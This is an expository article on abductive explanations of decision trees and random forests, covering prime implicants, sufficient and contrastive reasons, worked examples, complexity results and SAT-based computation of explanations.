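# Abductive explanations of decision trees and random forests: prime implicants and why explanations grow large

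## Trees, forests and prime implicants

An abductive explanation of a classifier's prediction is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other facts are. If a loan model rejects everyone who has neither income nor property, then "no income, no property" explains the rejection of any such applicant, whatever their age or address. The set is a prime implicant of the model if dropping any single fact would break the guarantee. The concept comes from mid-twentieth-century work on simplifying logical formulas. Such explanations exist for every kind of classifier, but much of the research concerns decision trees and random forests because both consist of simple tests that translate directly into logic. A forest of a hundred trees tends to need a longer explanation than one tree does, and researchers have tried to explain the extra length and reduce it.

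### How the models classify

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. The first test, at the root, checks one feature of the input, such as whether a patient has chest pain. Each answer leads down a branch to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. Each input follows exactly one path. The conditions along that path (the tests with their answers) guarantee the class, because any other input that meets them reaches the same leaf. This is why trees have a reputation for being easy to read. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability, and then show that a path can still contain conditions that the prediction does not depend on.

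Single trees also tend to overfit, which means that they pick up accidents of the training data. Breiman's random forest, introduced in 2001, trains many trees instead of one. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data and has only a random part of the features to choose its tests from, so the trees differ, and their combined prediction is more stable than any one of them, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues explain in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021). Every tree's output counts as one vote, and the majority wins. With two classes, coded 1 and 0, and m trees T₁ to Tₘ, the forest F works like this:

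F(x) = 1 if T₁(x) + … + Tₘ(x) > m/2, and F(x) = 0 otherwise.

Software does not always follow this rule, and a logical guarantee covers only the voting rule encoded in the formula. The scikit-learn library averages the trees' probability estimates instead of counting votes, so Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, overrode that part of the library before they ran their experiments.

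Izza and Marques-Silva also give an example of a forest small enough to check by hand. It predicts heart disease from four features: blocked arteries, good blood circulation, chest pain and weight. The patient in the example has blocked arteries and chest pain, lacks good circulation, and has a weight of 70.

| Tree | Outputs "yes" exactly when | Output for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arteries are blocked and there is chest pain | yes |
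| 2 | circulation is not good and weight is above 75 | no |
| 3 | circulation is good and arteries are blocked, or circulation is not good and there is chest pain | yes |

Two of the three trees output "yes", so the forest predicts heart disease. But no single path leads to that prediction, so anyone who wants a reason for it has to construct one.

### From features to conditions

Logical formulas use true-or-false variables, but many features take other values, so Izza and Marques-Silva convert them. A yes-or-no feature such as chest pain stays as it is. A categorical feature such as blood type gets one variable per value, and a test like "blood type is A or B" becomes an "or" over two of these variables. For a numeric feature, they collect every threshold at which any tree in the forest splits it, sort the thresholds, and give each interval between them its own variable. Weight has a single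 threshold in the heart-disease forest, so it reduces to one condition, whether weight is above 75. The conversion loses nothing that affects the prediction, because weights in the same interval, such as 70 and 74, take the same branch in every tree.

With more thresholds, the explanations depend on which conditions they are allowed to use. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a tree that splits age at 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30. The tree classifies a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 as "yes". If an explanation may use only the intervals that contain the person's values, there is just one, "40 or over, with a BMI from 27 up to 30", which barely generalises. If it may use any bound that the person satisfies, there are two broader ones: "40 or over, with a BMI of at least 25" and "18 or over, with a BMI of at least 27".

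Turning features into yes-or-no variables also affects how long an explanation looks. The *Sufficient Reasons* page in the documentation for PyXAI, a Python library of explanation tools, includes a forest of 100 trees trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants. The eleven features become 70 yes-or-no variables. For one defendant, the library returns an explanation of seven conditions, then condenses the same explanation to five statements about features, such as "Number_of_Priors <= 0.5". Darwiche mentions forests in which this kind of splitting gives a single feature thousands of values.

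Conditions on the same feature are also linked. For example, anyone over 60 must be over 25. Researchers call a list of such links a domain theory. If the encoding omits it, an explanation must guarantee the prediction even for impossible inputs.

### Sufficient reasons

A set of conditions is an implicant of a prediction if it forces the prediction whatever the remaining conditions are. If all its conditions come from the instance (the particular input under discussion), it is an abductive explanation. Write v for the instance, f for the model and X for a set of v's conditions. The requirement is:

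for every input x, if x agrees with v on X, then f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation always exists because the complete list of the instance's conditions trivially qualifies, but an explanation is useful only if some conditions have been dropped. A sufficient reason is an abductive explanation X that contains no smaller one, so for every proper subset of X, some input agrees with v on that subset but gets a different prediction. To check this, it is enough to try removing each condition of X on its own. Adding conditions to an abductive explanation never invalidates it, so if any proper subset of X worked, X minus some single condition would work too. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) states this step for any class of models.

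For the heart-disease patient, the set {blocked arteries, chest pain} is an implicant because two of the three trees output "yes" whatever the patient's circulation and weight. Tree 1 outputs "yes" directly. Tree 3 tests circulation first. If circulation is good, it then tests the arteries, which are blocked, and if not, it tests chest pain, which is present, so it outputs "yes" either way.

Next, change the patient one condition at a time. With clear arteries, Tree 1 switches to "no". Tree 2 already outputs "no" because the weight is only 70, and the prediction flips. Without chest pain, the same two trees output "no" and the prediction flips again. Neither condition can go, even when the other three keep their values. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain both, and since the two together are enough, {blocked arteries, chest pain} is the only one. (It is sufficient for the forest's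 prediction, of course, and not for heart disease.)

Reading an explanation directly off the trees gives a worse result. For a single tree, the direct reason is the set of conditions on the path that the instance follows. Audemard and colleagues extend this to forests by taking the union of the paths in the trees that vote for the predicted class. For the patient, Tree 1 contributes blocked arteries and chest pain, while Tree 3 contributes chest pain and the lack of good circulation. The union has three conditions, but the one on circulation is unnecessary because the outcome is the same either way. Seeing this requires checking a branch of Tree 3 that the patient did not follow, and doing such checks by eye is impractical for a hundred trees.

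Many instances have several sufficient reasons, and these can differ in length. Another three-tree forest, from the same paper by Audemard and colleagues, separates *Cattleya* orchids from other orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot grows from the side of an older one. The forest classifies a plant with one or two leaves and none of the other three features as not a *Cattleya*. There are two sufficient reasons for this: {not sympodial} and {not fragrant, flowers not large}. The pair is subset-minimal because removing either condition would make it insufficient, but only {not sympodial} is a smallest sufficient reason, meaning one with the fewest conditions. For this plant, PyXAI's ordinary function returns the pair, and users have to call a separate function to get the single condition.

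In the orchid forest, the first tree always outputs "no" for a plant that is not sympodial. The second "no" needed for a majority comes from the third tree if the plant has one or two leaves, and from the second tree otherwise. So a condition can fix the forest's prediction without fixing which trees form the majority, and a check that examines each tree separately can miss this.

### Where the names come from

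Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, cite three papers for the notion of a prime implicant: Willard Quine's 1952 and 1959 papers on simplifying truth functions, and Edward McCluskey's 1956 paper on minimising Boolean functions, which map yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. Artificial intelligence researchers later used prime implicants in fault diagnosis, where a minimal statement about the health of some components has to fit the observed behaviour of a device.

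Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain individual predictions. They compiled classifiers that compute probabilities into decision diagrams that give the same answer on every input. They then looked for prime implicants that match the instance, which they called PI-explanations. One classifier predicted the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For a single Republican, they found 30 PI-explanations, and the two shortest fixed nine votes each.

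*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) arrives at the same object through abduction, which is inference from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. The observation is the prediction, the background theory is the model written as constraints, and the candidate hypotheses are the instance's feature values. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that, together with the theory, entails the prediction. A subset-minimal explanation is then a prime implicant of the formula "theory implies prediction". The approach needs only a solver that can answer entailment questions, not a compiled diagram, and the paper tests it on neural networks. The name "abductive explanation" and its abbreviation AXp come from this line of work.

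Darwiche's group in Los Angeles uses the name "sufficient reason". Darwiche and Hirth adopted it in place of "PI-explanation" to distinguish it from other notions, such as the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". Darwiche later credited the term to their paper, although he and Hirth had acknowledged there that Lindner and Möllney had also used it, in work on moral judgments. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, treat "sufficient reason", "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as equivalent.

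The word "minimal" is the main source of confusion, because some authors use it for sets from which no element can be removed and others use it for sets of the smallest size.

| Source | Guarantee only | Nothing can go | Fewest of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | no name | PI-explanation | shortest PI-explanation |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | explanation | subset-minimal explanation | cardinality-minimal explanation |
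| Audemard and colleagues | abductive explanation | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason |
| *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason | minimum sufficient reason |

Different papers may use "minimal sufficient reason" to mean either a sufficient reason with the fewest possible conditions or one from which no condition can be removed without losing sufficiency. The lengths they report may therefore not be comparable.

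All these definitions assume that the instance has a value for every feature. *ReasonX* (2026) points out that if some values are missing, different ways of filling them in can lead to different predictions, so a sufficient reason has no single prediction to guarantee.

### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason explains why the model made a prediction, but a rejected loan applicant may care more about what would have changed it. In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) describe an applicant, Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The model accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or property owners, so it rejects her. Her sufficient reason is {not male, not an owner}. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they are free to vary and all the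 others stay fixed. {Gender} and {ownership} are both contrastive explanations for Alice, because changing either one alone would reverse the decision.

The definition of a contrastive explanation requires only that some change to its features flips the prediction, so when features have more than two values, other changes to the same features may not flip it. In Darwiche's example, Lara is a patient with diabetes who is overweight and has blood type A. Her weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation of her positive result, but only three of the six ways to change both flip the prediction.

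Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the sufficient reasons for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no member can be removed without missing one of those sets. The researchers derived the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis.

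A set X of fixed features guarantees the prediction exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to vary, and some choice of values for them changes the prediction, so X does not guarantee it. Conversely, if X does not guarantee the prediction, some input agrees with the instance on X but gets a different class. The features on which the two inputs differ all lie outside X and include a contrastive explanation, so X does not hit every contrastive explanation. The minimal sets that guarantee the prediction are therefore the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation.

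The heart-disease patient has two contrastive explanations, {blocked arteries} and {chest pain}, so a set that hits both must include both features. Darwiche and Hirth's paper gives the example of Greg, a college applicant. The college admits people who passed the entrance exam and who also have an earlier application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. He would be rejected if he had failed the exam, or if he had neither the earlier application nor the work experience. His contrastive explanations are therefore {exam} and {earlier application, work experience}. A minimal set that hits both contains the exam and one of the other two, so his two sufficient reasons are {exam, earlier application} and {exam, work experience}.

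The theorem limits how short a sufficient reason can be. If a prediction has ten contrastive explanations, no two of which share a feature, then every sufficient reason for it has at least ten features.

### Explainers without a guarantee

The best-known explanation tools, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, do not guarantee the prediction as a prime implicant does. LIME samples inputs close to the instance and fits a simpler model to the classifier's predictions on them. SHAP gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. Anchors looks for a set of conditions under which the prediction very probably stays the same. Audemard and colleagues note that a prime implicant of LIME's simple model is easy to compute but does not guarantee the forest's prediction, because the simple model only approximates the forest. Izza and Marques-Silva warn that a heuristic explanation for one input may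 also fit another input to which the classifier assigns a different class.

If {no good circulation, chest pain} is fixed in the heart-disease forest while the arteries and the weight condition vary, three of the four combinations lead to "yes". The exception is a person with clear arteries and a weight of 75 or less. If all four combinations are equally likely, the forest outputs "yes" for 75% of the inputs that match the set, so a tool with a threshold of 70% would accept it. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. For a PI-explanation, the corresponding probability is always 1.

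A heuristic can return only part of a sufficient reason, which Darwiche and Hirth call an optimistic approximation, or a sufficient reason plus extra conditions, which they call a pessimistic one. For the patient, {chest pain} alone would be optimistic, and the three-condition direct reason would be pessimistic, although it still guarantees the prediction.

In experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found that SHAP's output, though heuristic, correlated strongly with contrastive explanations. LIME and Anchors need only the classifier's outputs, whereas computing a sufficient reason requires access to the trees.

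## Proofs about single trees

The path an instance follows through a decision tree guarantees the prediction, but it can be far longer or far shorter than a sufficient reason.

### Unnecessary conditions on a path

Izza and colleagues demonstrate the first problem with a function of four yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄).

They trained a tree on all 16 possible inputs. It tests x₁ first and, if x₁ is 1, it tests x₂. If both are 1, it outputs 1. Otherwise it goes on to x₃ and x₄. The path for the instance (1, 0, 1, 1) has four conditions: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. But the last two make the function true whatever x₁ and x₂ are, so {x₃, x₄} is a sufficient reason, half as long as the path. The extra conditions come from the order of the tests. Every tree has to start with some feature, and that feature stays on the path even if it doesn't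 matter for the instance.

The gap grows with the number of features. One example is a function of n features, grouped in pairs, that is true if both features of at least one pair are 1. In the instance (1, 0, 1, 0, …, 1, 0, 1, 1), every pair except the last fails at its second feature, so the path has n conditions. The last pair alone is a sufficient reason with two conditions, so the gap is n − 2. With 20 features, 18 of the path's 20 conditions are unnecessary. Pruning the tree would not help, because removing any node would give some inputs the wrong class.

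This tree is very large, though, because a pair can fail at its first or second feature, and each case needs its own copy of all the later tests. Four features take 6 tests, and twenty take 2,046. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, obtained a similar gap from a small tree. Their function is "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ". Whichever feature a tree tests first, the answer 1 settles the output, and the answer 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Any tree that classifies every input correctly and makes no unnecessary tests is therefore a chain of m tests. If an input has its only 1 at the last test, its path has m conditions, but that single 1 is a sufficient reason. Every order of the tests has such an input, so a learning algorithm can't avoid the gap by choosing a better order.

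However, the proof is about the longest path, and just one of the 2ᵐ inputs has its only 1 at the end of the chain. Half of all inputs leave the chain after one test. If all inputs are equally likely, the average path has fewer than one unnecessary condition for any m.

Unnecessary conditions also occur in very small trees. Izza and colleagues ran Interpretable AI's software, which searches for optimal trees, on PlayTennis, a textbook dataset about whether the weather is good enough for a game. The resulting tree tests humidity first and outputs "play" if it is normal. If humidity is high, the tree tests the outlook and outputs "play" only if it is overcast. On a humid, overcast day the path is {humidity high, outlook overcast}, but {outlook overcast} is enough, because the tree outputs "play" on overcast days whatever the humidity.

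Their 2022 paper includes a tree that other researchers had produced for tic-tac-toe positions with a tool for "optimal sparse" trees. One path has five conditions: an X in the bottom-right and top-right squares, and no X in the centre, top-left or bottom-left, but the two X's alone guarantee the prediction. Minimising the size of the whole tree does not necessarily minimise the explanation of each prediction.

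A tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a prime implicant of its class. The tree for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" meets this requirement, since both values always matter. But even the tree for "x₁ and x₂" fails it. If the tree tests x₁ first, the input (1, 0) follows the path {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0}, although x₂ = 0 alone determines the class. Izza and colleagues argue that trees without redundant paths must be very rare in practice, and most of the trees they learned from data had redundant paths.

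### Computing a sufficient reason

A computer can remove the unnecessary conditions quickly. The method looks at the paths that lead to the other class and lists, for each one, the features on which the instance disagrees with it. In the four-feature tree, four paths lead to output 0:

| Path to output 0 | Features on which (1, 0, 1, 1) disagrees |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₁, x₃ |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₁, x₄ |
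| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₃ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₄ |

Fixing a set of features blocks all these paths, and so guarantees the prediction, exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every list. The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the lists, as with contrastive explanations. Here x₃ and x₄ each form a list of their own, so every sufficient reason must contain both. Together they also hit the other two lists, so {x₃, x₄} is the only sufficient reason.

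For larger trees, a program can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, keeping each one whose removal would leave some list without a hit. One pass is enough because a feature that had to stay when the set was larger also has to stay when the set is smaller. There is at most one list per leaf, so the running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. Izza and colleagues also give a version that walks through the tree after each removal instead of storing the lists. In their 2020 experiments, removing the unnecessary conditions took at most 0.4 seconds per tree for one learning program and at most 5.4 seconds for another.

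Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that the contrastive explanations are the ones among these lists that contain no smaller list. In the example, they are {x₃} and {x₄}. An instance therefore has at most one contrastive explanation per leaf of the other class, and a program can find them all in polynomial time. The number of sufficient reasons has no such limit.

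### Sufficient reasons longer than the path

A sufficient reason can be long even though it contains nothing unnecessary. A selector tree, for example, takes k address bits and 2ᵏ data bits as input. It tests the address bits, which form the binary address of one data bit, then tests that data bit and outputs its value.

Suppose all the data bits are 1. All k + 1 conditions on the path are necessary. If an address bit is free, the address can select a different data bit, which is not fixed and may be 0. If the data bit on the path is free, it may itself be 0. So the path is a sufficient reason, and this tree has none of the redundancy described above.

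But "all data bits are 1" also guarantees the output, because every address then leads to a 1. This sufficient reason is subset-minimal, because if any one data bit is free, some input has a 0 there and an address that points to it. It has 2ᵏ conditions. With k = 3, the path has 4 conditions and this reason has 8. With k = 5, the path has 6 and this reason has 32.

There are also sufficient reasons between the two. If an explanation fixes only some of the address bits, it must also fix every data bit that the remaining addresses can reach. With k = 5, this gives 32 sufficient reasons for the same prediction:

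| Address bits fixed | Data bits fixed | Conditions in total | Number of such reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 5 |
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The depth of a tree therefore limits the length of some sufficient reasons but not all of them. Every instance has at least one that is no longer than its path, because removing conditions from the path until no more can be removed always leaves a sufficient reason. A program that starts from all 37 conditions of the instance can return a longer one. If it tries to remove the address bits first, it removes all five and then cannot remove any of the data bits, so it returns an explanation with 32 conditions, although one with six exists.

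Izza and colleagues call explanations "path-restricted" if they use only conditions on the path, and "path-unrestricted" otherwise. One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a post, based on its length, its author and whether it starts a new thread. The tree outputs "skips" for every long post, so the path for a long follow-up by an unknown author has one condition, {long}. But {follow-up, unknown author} is also a sufficient reason, because the tree also outputs "skips" for short posts of that kind. In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues consider only the path-restricted explanation to be of interest, since it reflects how the tree reached its output. That is reasonable for someone inspecting the tree, but an author thinking of shortening the post would learn more from the other explanation, which holds at any length.

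### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

An explanation built from the path has no more conditions than the depth of the tree, but it may not be a smallest sufficient reason. Audemard and colleagues give a tree for identifying *Cattleya* orchids. For a sympodial plant with large, fragrant flowers and one or two leaves, the path contains all four conditions. If a program drops "fragrant" first, it is left with {one or two leaves, large flowers, sympodial}. If it drops "one or two leaves" first, it can also drop "large flowers", which leaves {fragrant, sympodial}. A single pass provides no way to determine in advance which order is better.

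Finding the smallest reason means finding the hitting set with the fewest elements. This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary lists, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that it remains NP-hard even when the lists must come from a decision tree.

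Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem. Take a set of points connected by arrows, with no way to follow the arrows in a circle. The task is to choose as few points as possible so that every other point has an arrow coming in from a chosen one. Such a choice is called a dominating set. The researchers turn any problem of this kind into a decision tree with one yes-or-no feature per point:

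1. Put the points in an order in which every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one.
2. Build a chain of tests that runs through the points from last to first. If every answer is 1, output 1.
3. If the answer for some point is 0, test the points that have an arrow into it. Output 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Because arrows into a point come only from earlier points, the tests in step 3 never repeat a test from the chain. The instance to explain has the value 1 for every feature. Each path to output 0 belongs to one point, and the instance differs from the path on that point and on all the points with an arrow into it. An explanation has to include at least one of these points for each path. This is the requirement for a dominating set, so the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest dominating set are the same. In the paper's example with six points, two of them dominate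 the rest, so two of the six conditions are enough for the prediction.

The problem remains hard when the search is limited to short explanations. A program could look for an explanation with at most s of the n features by trying every set of that size, but the number of sets grows roughly like nˢ. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves that the problem is W[2]-hard in the size of the explanation, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can keep s out of the exponent of n. The proof converts a hitting-set problem directly into a tree that changes its output for one particular input per set to be hit.

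Finding the smallest reason is, unexpectedly, harder for a tree than for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can easily find the smallest reason for a perceptron's prediction by ranking the features by how strongly they support it and taking them from the top until the prediction is certain. Multilayer neural networks are harder to explain than either. Even checking whether a proposed reason guarantees the prediction is intractable for these networks under standard assumptions, whereas it takes polynomial time for trees and perceptrons.

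In practice, researchers use a solver to find a smallest reason. Audemard and colleagues turn each list into a hard constraint that the explanation include at least one of its features, and add a soft constraint for each feature that it be left out. The solver must satisfy all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as possible. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) proved in *EXPLAINER* that the number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, need only grow polynomially. Each call may still take exponential time in the worst case.

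### How many reasons an instance can have

The selector tree with k = 5 has 32 sufficient reasons for one instance, and its tests share the same five address bits. A tree of the same shape has many more sufficient reasons if every test uses a different feature. Audemard and colleagues count them from the bottom up. A sufficient reason either fixes the condition at the root and adds a reason for the subtree that the instance enters, or leaves the root free and combines one reason for each subtree. If each subtree has r reasons, the whole tree has r + r².

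A tree with a single test has one reason, so trees with two to six levels of tests have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 reasons. The six-level tree has 63 features, but each path has only six conditions. In general, the number of reasons for n features is at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2), rounded down. The paper states this for every instance, but leaving the root free works only if both subtrees give the instance the same class. The bound therefore holds for an instance that would get the same output at every bottom test, but not for every instance.

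Considering only the smallest reasons does not always help, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. The researchers describe another tree in which each level except the last has a main test and a backup test. If the main test gives 1, the tree goes on to the next level, and if it gives 0, the backup test decides the output. Suppose every feature of the instance has the value 1. A reason then has to fix either the main or the backup feature at each level before the last, as well as the single feature at the last level. With n features, there are 2^((n−1)/2) smallest reasons. For 21 features, that makes 1,024 smallest reasons with 11 conditions each.

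A single sufficient reason can therefore be a poor summary of why an instance received its prediction. For a fuller summary, Audemard and colleagues look for necessary conditions, which appear in every sufficient reason, and relevant conditions, which appear in at least one. Both are easy to find once every list that contains a smaller one is removed. The necessary conditions are those that appear alone in a list, and the relevant conditions are all those in the remaining lists. One image of a handwritten digit had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, but only 6 necessary conditions and 94 relevant ones.

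### Worst cases and learned trees

To prove a worst-case result, it is enough to construct one bad tree and one bad instance. Such a proof gives no information about how often learning algorithms produce trees like that, or how often real inputs follow the bad paths. Audemard and colleagues tested trees learned from 90 datasets, with ten trees per dataset, no limit on depth and at most 100 instances per tree. The number of sufficient reasons was often enormous there too. Four of the datasets show the range:

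| Dataset | Sufficient reasons, median | Sufficient reasons, maximum | Contrastive explanations, median | Smallest reasons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 16 | 444 | 13 | 2 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 54 | 2 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 50 | 4 |
| MNIST (digits 3 and 8) | 14,849,376 | 16,922,386,736,640 | 62 | 32 |

Finding a smallest reason, by contrast, was usually feasible in the experiments, even though the problem is computationally hard. The solver listed every smallest reason for every tested instance in 87 of the 90 datasets, and in the other three it reached the limit of 10,000 reasons for at most 16 instances in 1,000. The simple method of dropping conditions from the path also often found a smallest reason. Of the 12 datasets for which the paper gives lengths, only one had a different median for the two methods, with 14 conditions for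 the simple method and 13 for the solver. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on worst cases, and suggest looking for the properties of a model that determine how hard it is to explain in practice.

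## How a forest's sufficient reason is computed

For a single tree, a program can list every path to the other class and fix enough features to block them all. A forest's prediction changes only if enough trees change their outputs together, so the program would have to consider combinations of paths. A hundred trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore turn the forest into a logical formula and use a SAT solver to do the search.

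### The forest as a formula

The formula describes an input that agrees with the instance on a chosen set of conditions but gets a different prediction. If the solver finds such an input, the chosen conditions do not guarantee the prediction. If it proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists, and the conditions are an abductive explanation.

SAT solvers read a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins a few alternatives with "or", and all the clauses must hold together. The heart-disease forest predicts "yes" for the patient, and its formula has four kinds of clauses:

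1. Each path gives one clause. Tree 1 outputs "yes" if the arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, which becomes "the arteries are clear, or there is no chest pain, or Tree 1 outputs yes". The three trees have ten paths, so there are ten such clauses.
2. Each tree has exactly one output. Without this rule, the solver could assign both "yes" and "no" to Tree 1 and count it towards "no". (The worked example in the paper omits the rule, but the general encoding includes it.)
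3. The other class wins the vote, which here means that at least two trees output "no".
4. The patient's conditions hold. There are four of them (blocked arteries, no good circulation, chest pain, weight at most 75), each is a clause of its own, and the program may drop any of them.

The vote is the hard part to encode. With three trees, "at least two output no" takes three clauses, one for each pair, because at least one tree in every pair must output "no". Encoding "at least 51 of 100" the same way takes a clause for every group of 50 trees, or about 10²⁹ clauses. Izza and Marques-Silva avoid this with cardinality networks, which add variables for intermediate results of the count. Their formula for a 100-tree forest that classifies spoken vowels has 44,523 variables and 88,696 clauses.

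Audemard and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They give each tree one extra variable, which can be true only if the tree outputs the other class, and require more than half of these variables to be true. This makes the rule about single outputs unnecessary.

If there are more than two classes, counting the votes for one class is not enough. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, give an example with ten trees and three classes. A class with four votes wins if the other two get three each, but loses if one of them gets five. The formula has to compare the predicted class with a rival, and it can do so by counting. In a forest of m trees, the rival has more votes exactly when

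(trees that vote for the rival) + (trees that do not vote for the predicted class) > m.

A forest with 26 classes would need 25 such comparisons. Izza and Marques-Silva reduce them to two by letting the solver choose the rival class. Two are still needed because ties go to the class listed first, so a rival listed before the predicted class wins with an equal number of votes, while one listed after it needs an extra vote.

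### Dropping conditions one at a time

To get from the full list of conditions to a sufficient reason, the program removes one condition and calls the solver. If the formula is still unsatisfiable, the condition stays out. If the solver finds an input with a different prediction, the condition goes back in. For the heart-disease patient, this takes four calls:

| Condition removed | Conditions still fixed | Input for which "no" wins | Result |
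|---|---|---|---|
| weight at most 75 | blocked arteries, no good circulation, chest pain | none | stays out |
| no good circulation | blocked arteries, chest pain | none | stays out |
| blocked arteries | chest pain | clear arteries, good circulation, chest pain | goes back in |
| chest pain | blocked arteries | blocked arteries, no good circulation, no chest pain, weight 70 | goes back in |

The loop ends with {blocked arteries, chest pain}. One pass is enough, for the same reason as with single trees.

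The clauses that remain form a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), a set of clauses that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed. Here, only the instance's conditions count as removable. Existing general-purpose programs for extracting MUSes can therefore compute a sufficient reason. Contrastive explanations correspond to the minimal sets of conditions whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, so a program that lists both these sets and the MUSes gives both contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons.

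The heart-disease patient has only one sufficient reason, so the loop finds it regardless of the order in which it tries to remove conditions. Other instances have several, and the order determines which one the loop returns, as with single trees. The plant that the orchid forest classifies as not a *Cattleya* has two, {not sympodial} and {not fragrant, flowers not large}. The loop returns the pair only if it tries to remove "not sympodial" before either member of the pair. Of the 24 possible orders for the plant's four conditions, 8 lead to the pair and 16 to the single condition.

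### How hard the questions are

The loop relies on a solver because nobody knows a fast method that works for every forest. The following table compares forests with single trees:

| Question | One tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Does this set of conditions guarantee the prediction? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | DP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k conditions? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
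| Can a change to at most k features flip the prediction? | polynomial time | NP-complete |

A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence can confirm a "yes" answer, and in coNP if such evidence can confirm a "no" answer. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

The proofs convert formulas into forests. They start from a formula in disjunctive form, which joins several terms with "or", where each term joins conditions with "and". Izza and Marques-Silva turn a formula with n terms into a forest in two steps:

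1. For each term, build a tree that tests the term's conditions one after another and outputs 1 only if all of them hold.
2. Add n − 1 trees that consist of a single leaf and always output 1.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a majority is n. If at least one term is true, its tree and the n − 1 constant trees together give n votes, a majority. If no term is true, the constant trees give only n − 1 votes. The forest therefore computes the same function as the formula.

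For example, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" becomes a forest of three trees, one for each pair and one constant tree. With twenty features in ten pairs, the forest has 19 trees and 20 tests, whereas the single tree for this function in the previous section had 2,046 tests. A forest can be much more compact than a tree for the same function, but this also makes it harder to analyse, because a program has to work out the cases that the large tree lays out explicitly.

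Checking whether a set of conditions guarantees a forest's prediction is coNP-complete. Audemard and colleagues prove this using a standard coNP-complete problem, deciding whether a formula in disjunctive form is always true. For example, the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₁ or not x₂" is true for every input, although no single term is. The corresponding forest of five trees therefore always outputs 1, so even the empty set of conditions guarantees the prediction. A user can confirm that a set of conditions does not guarantee the prediction by running a single counterexample through the forest. When the set does guarantee the prediction, the evidence is the solver's proof that no counterexample exists, which can be very long.

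To recognise a sufficient reason, a program has to confirm that the set of conditions guarantees the prediction and find, for each condition, an input that meets all the others but gets a different class. DP is the class of problems that combine a coNP question with an NP question like this. The result rules out a polynomial-time method under standard assumptions, but the loop can still be practical. It calls the solver only once per condition, so its running time depends on how long those calls take.

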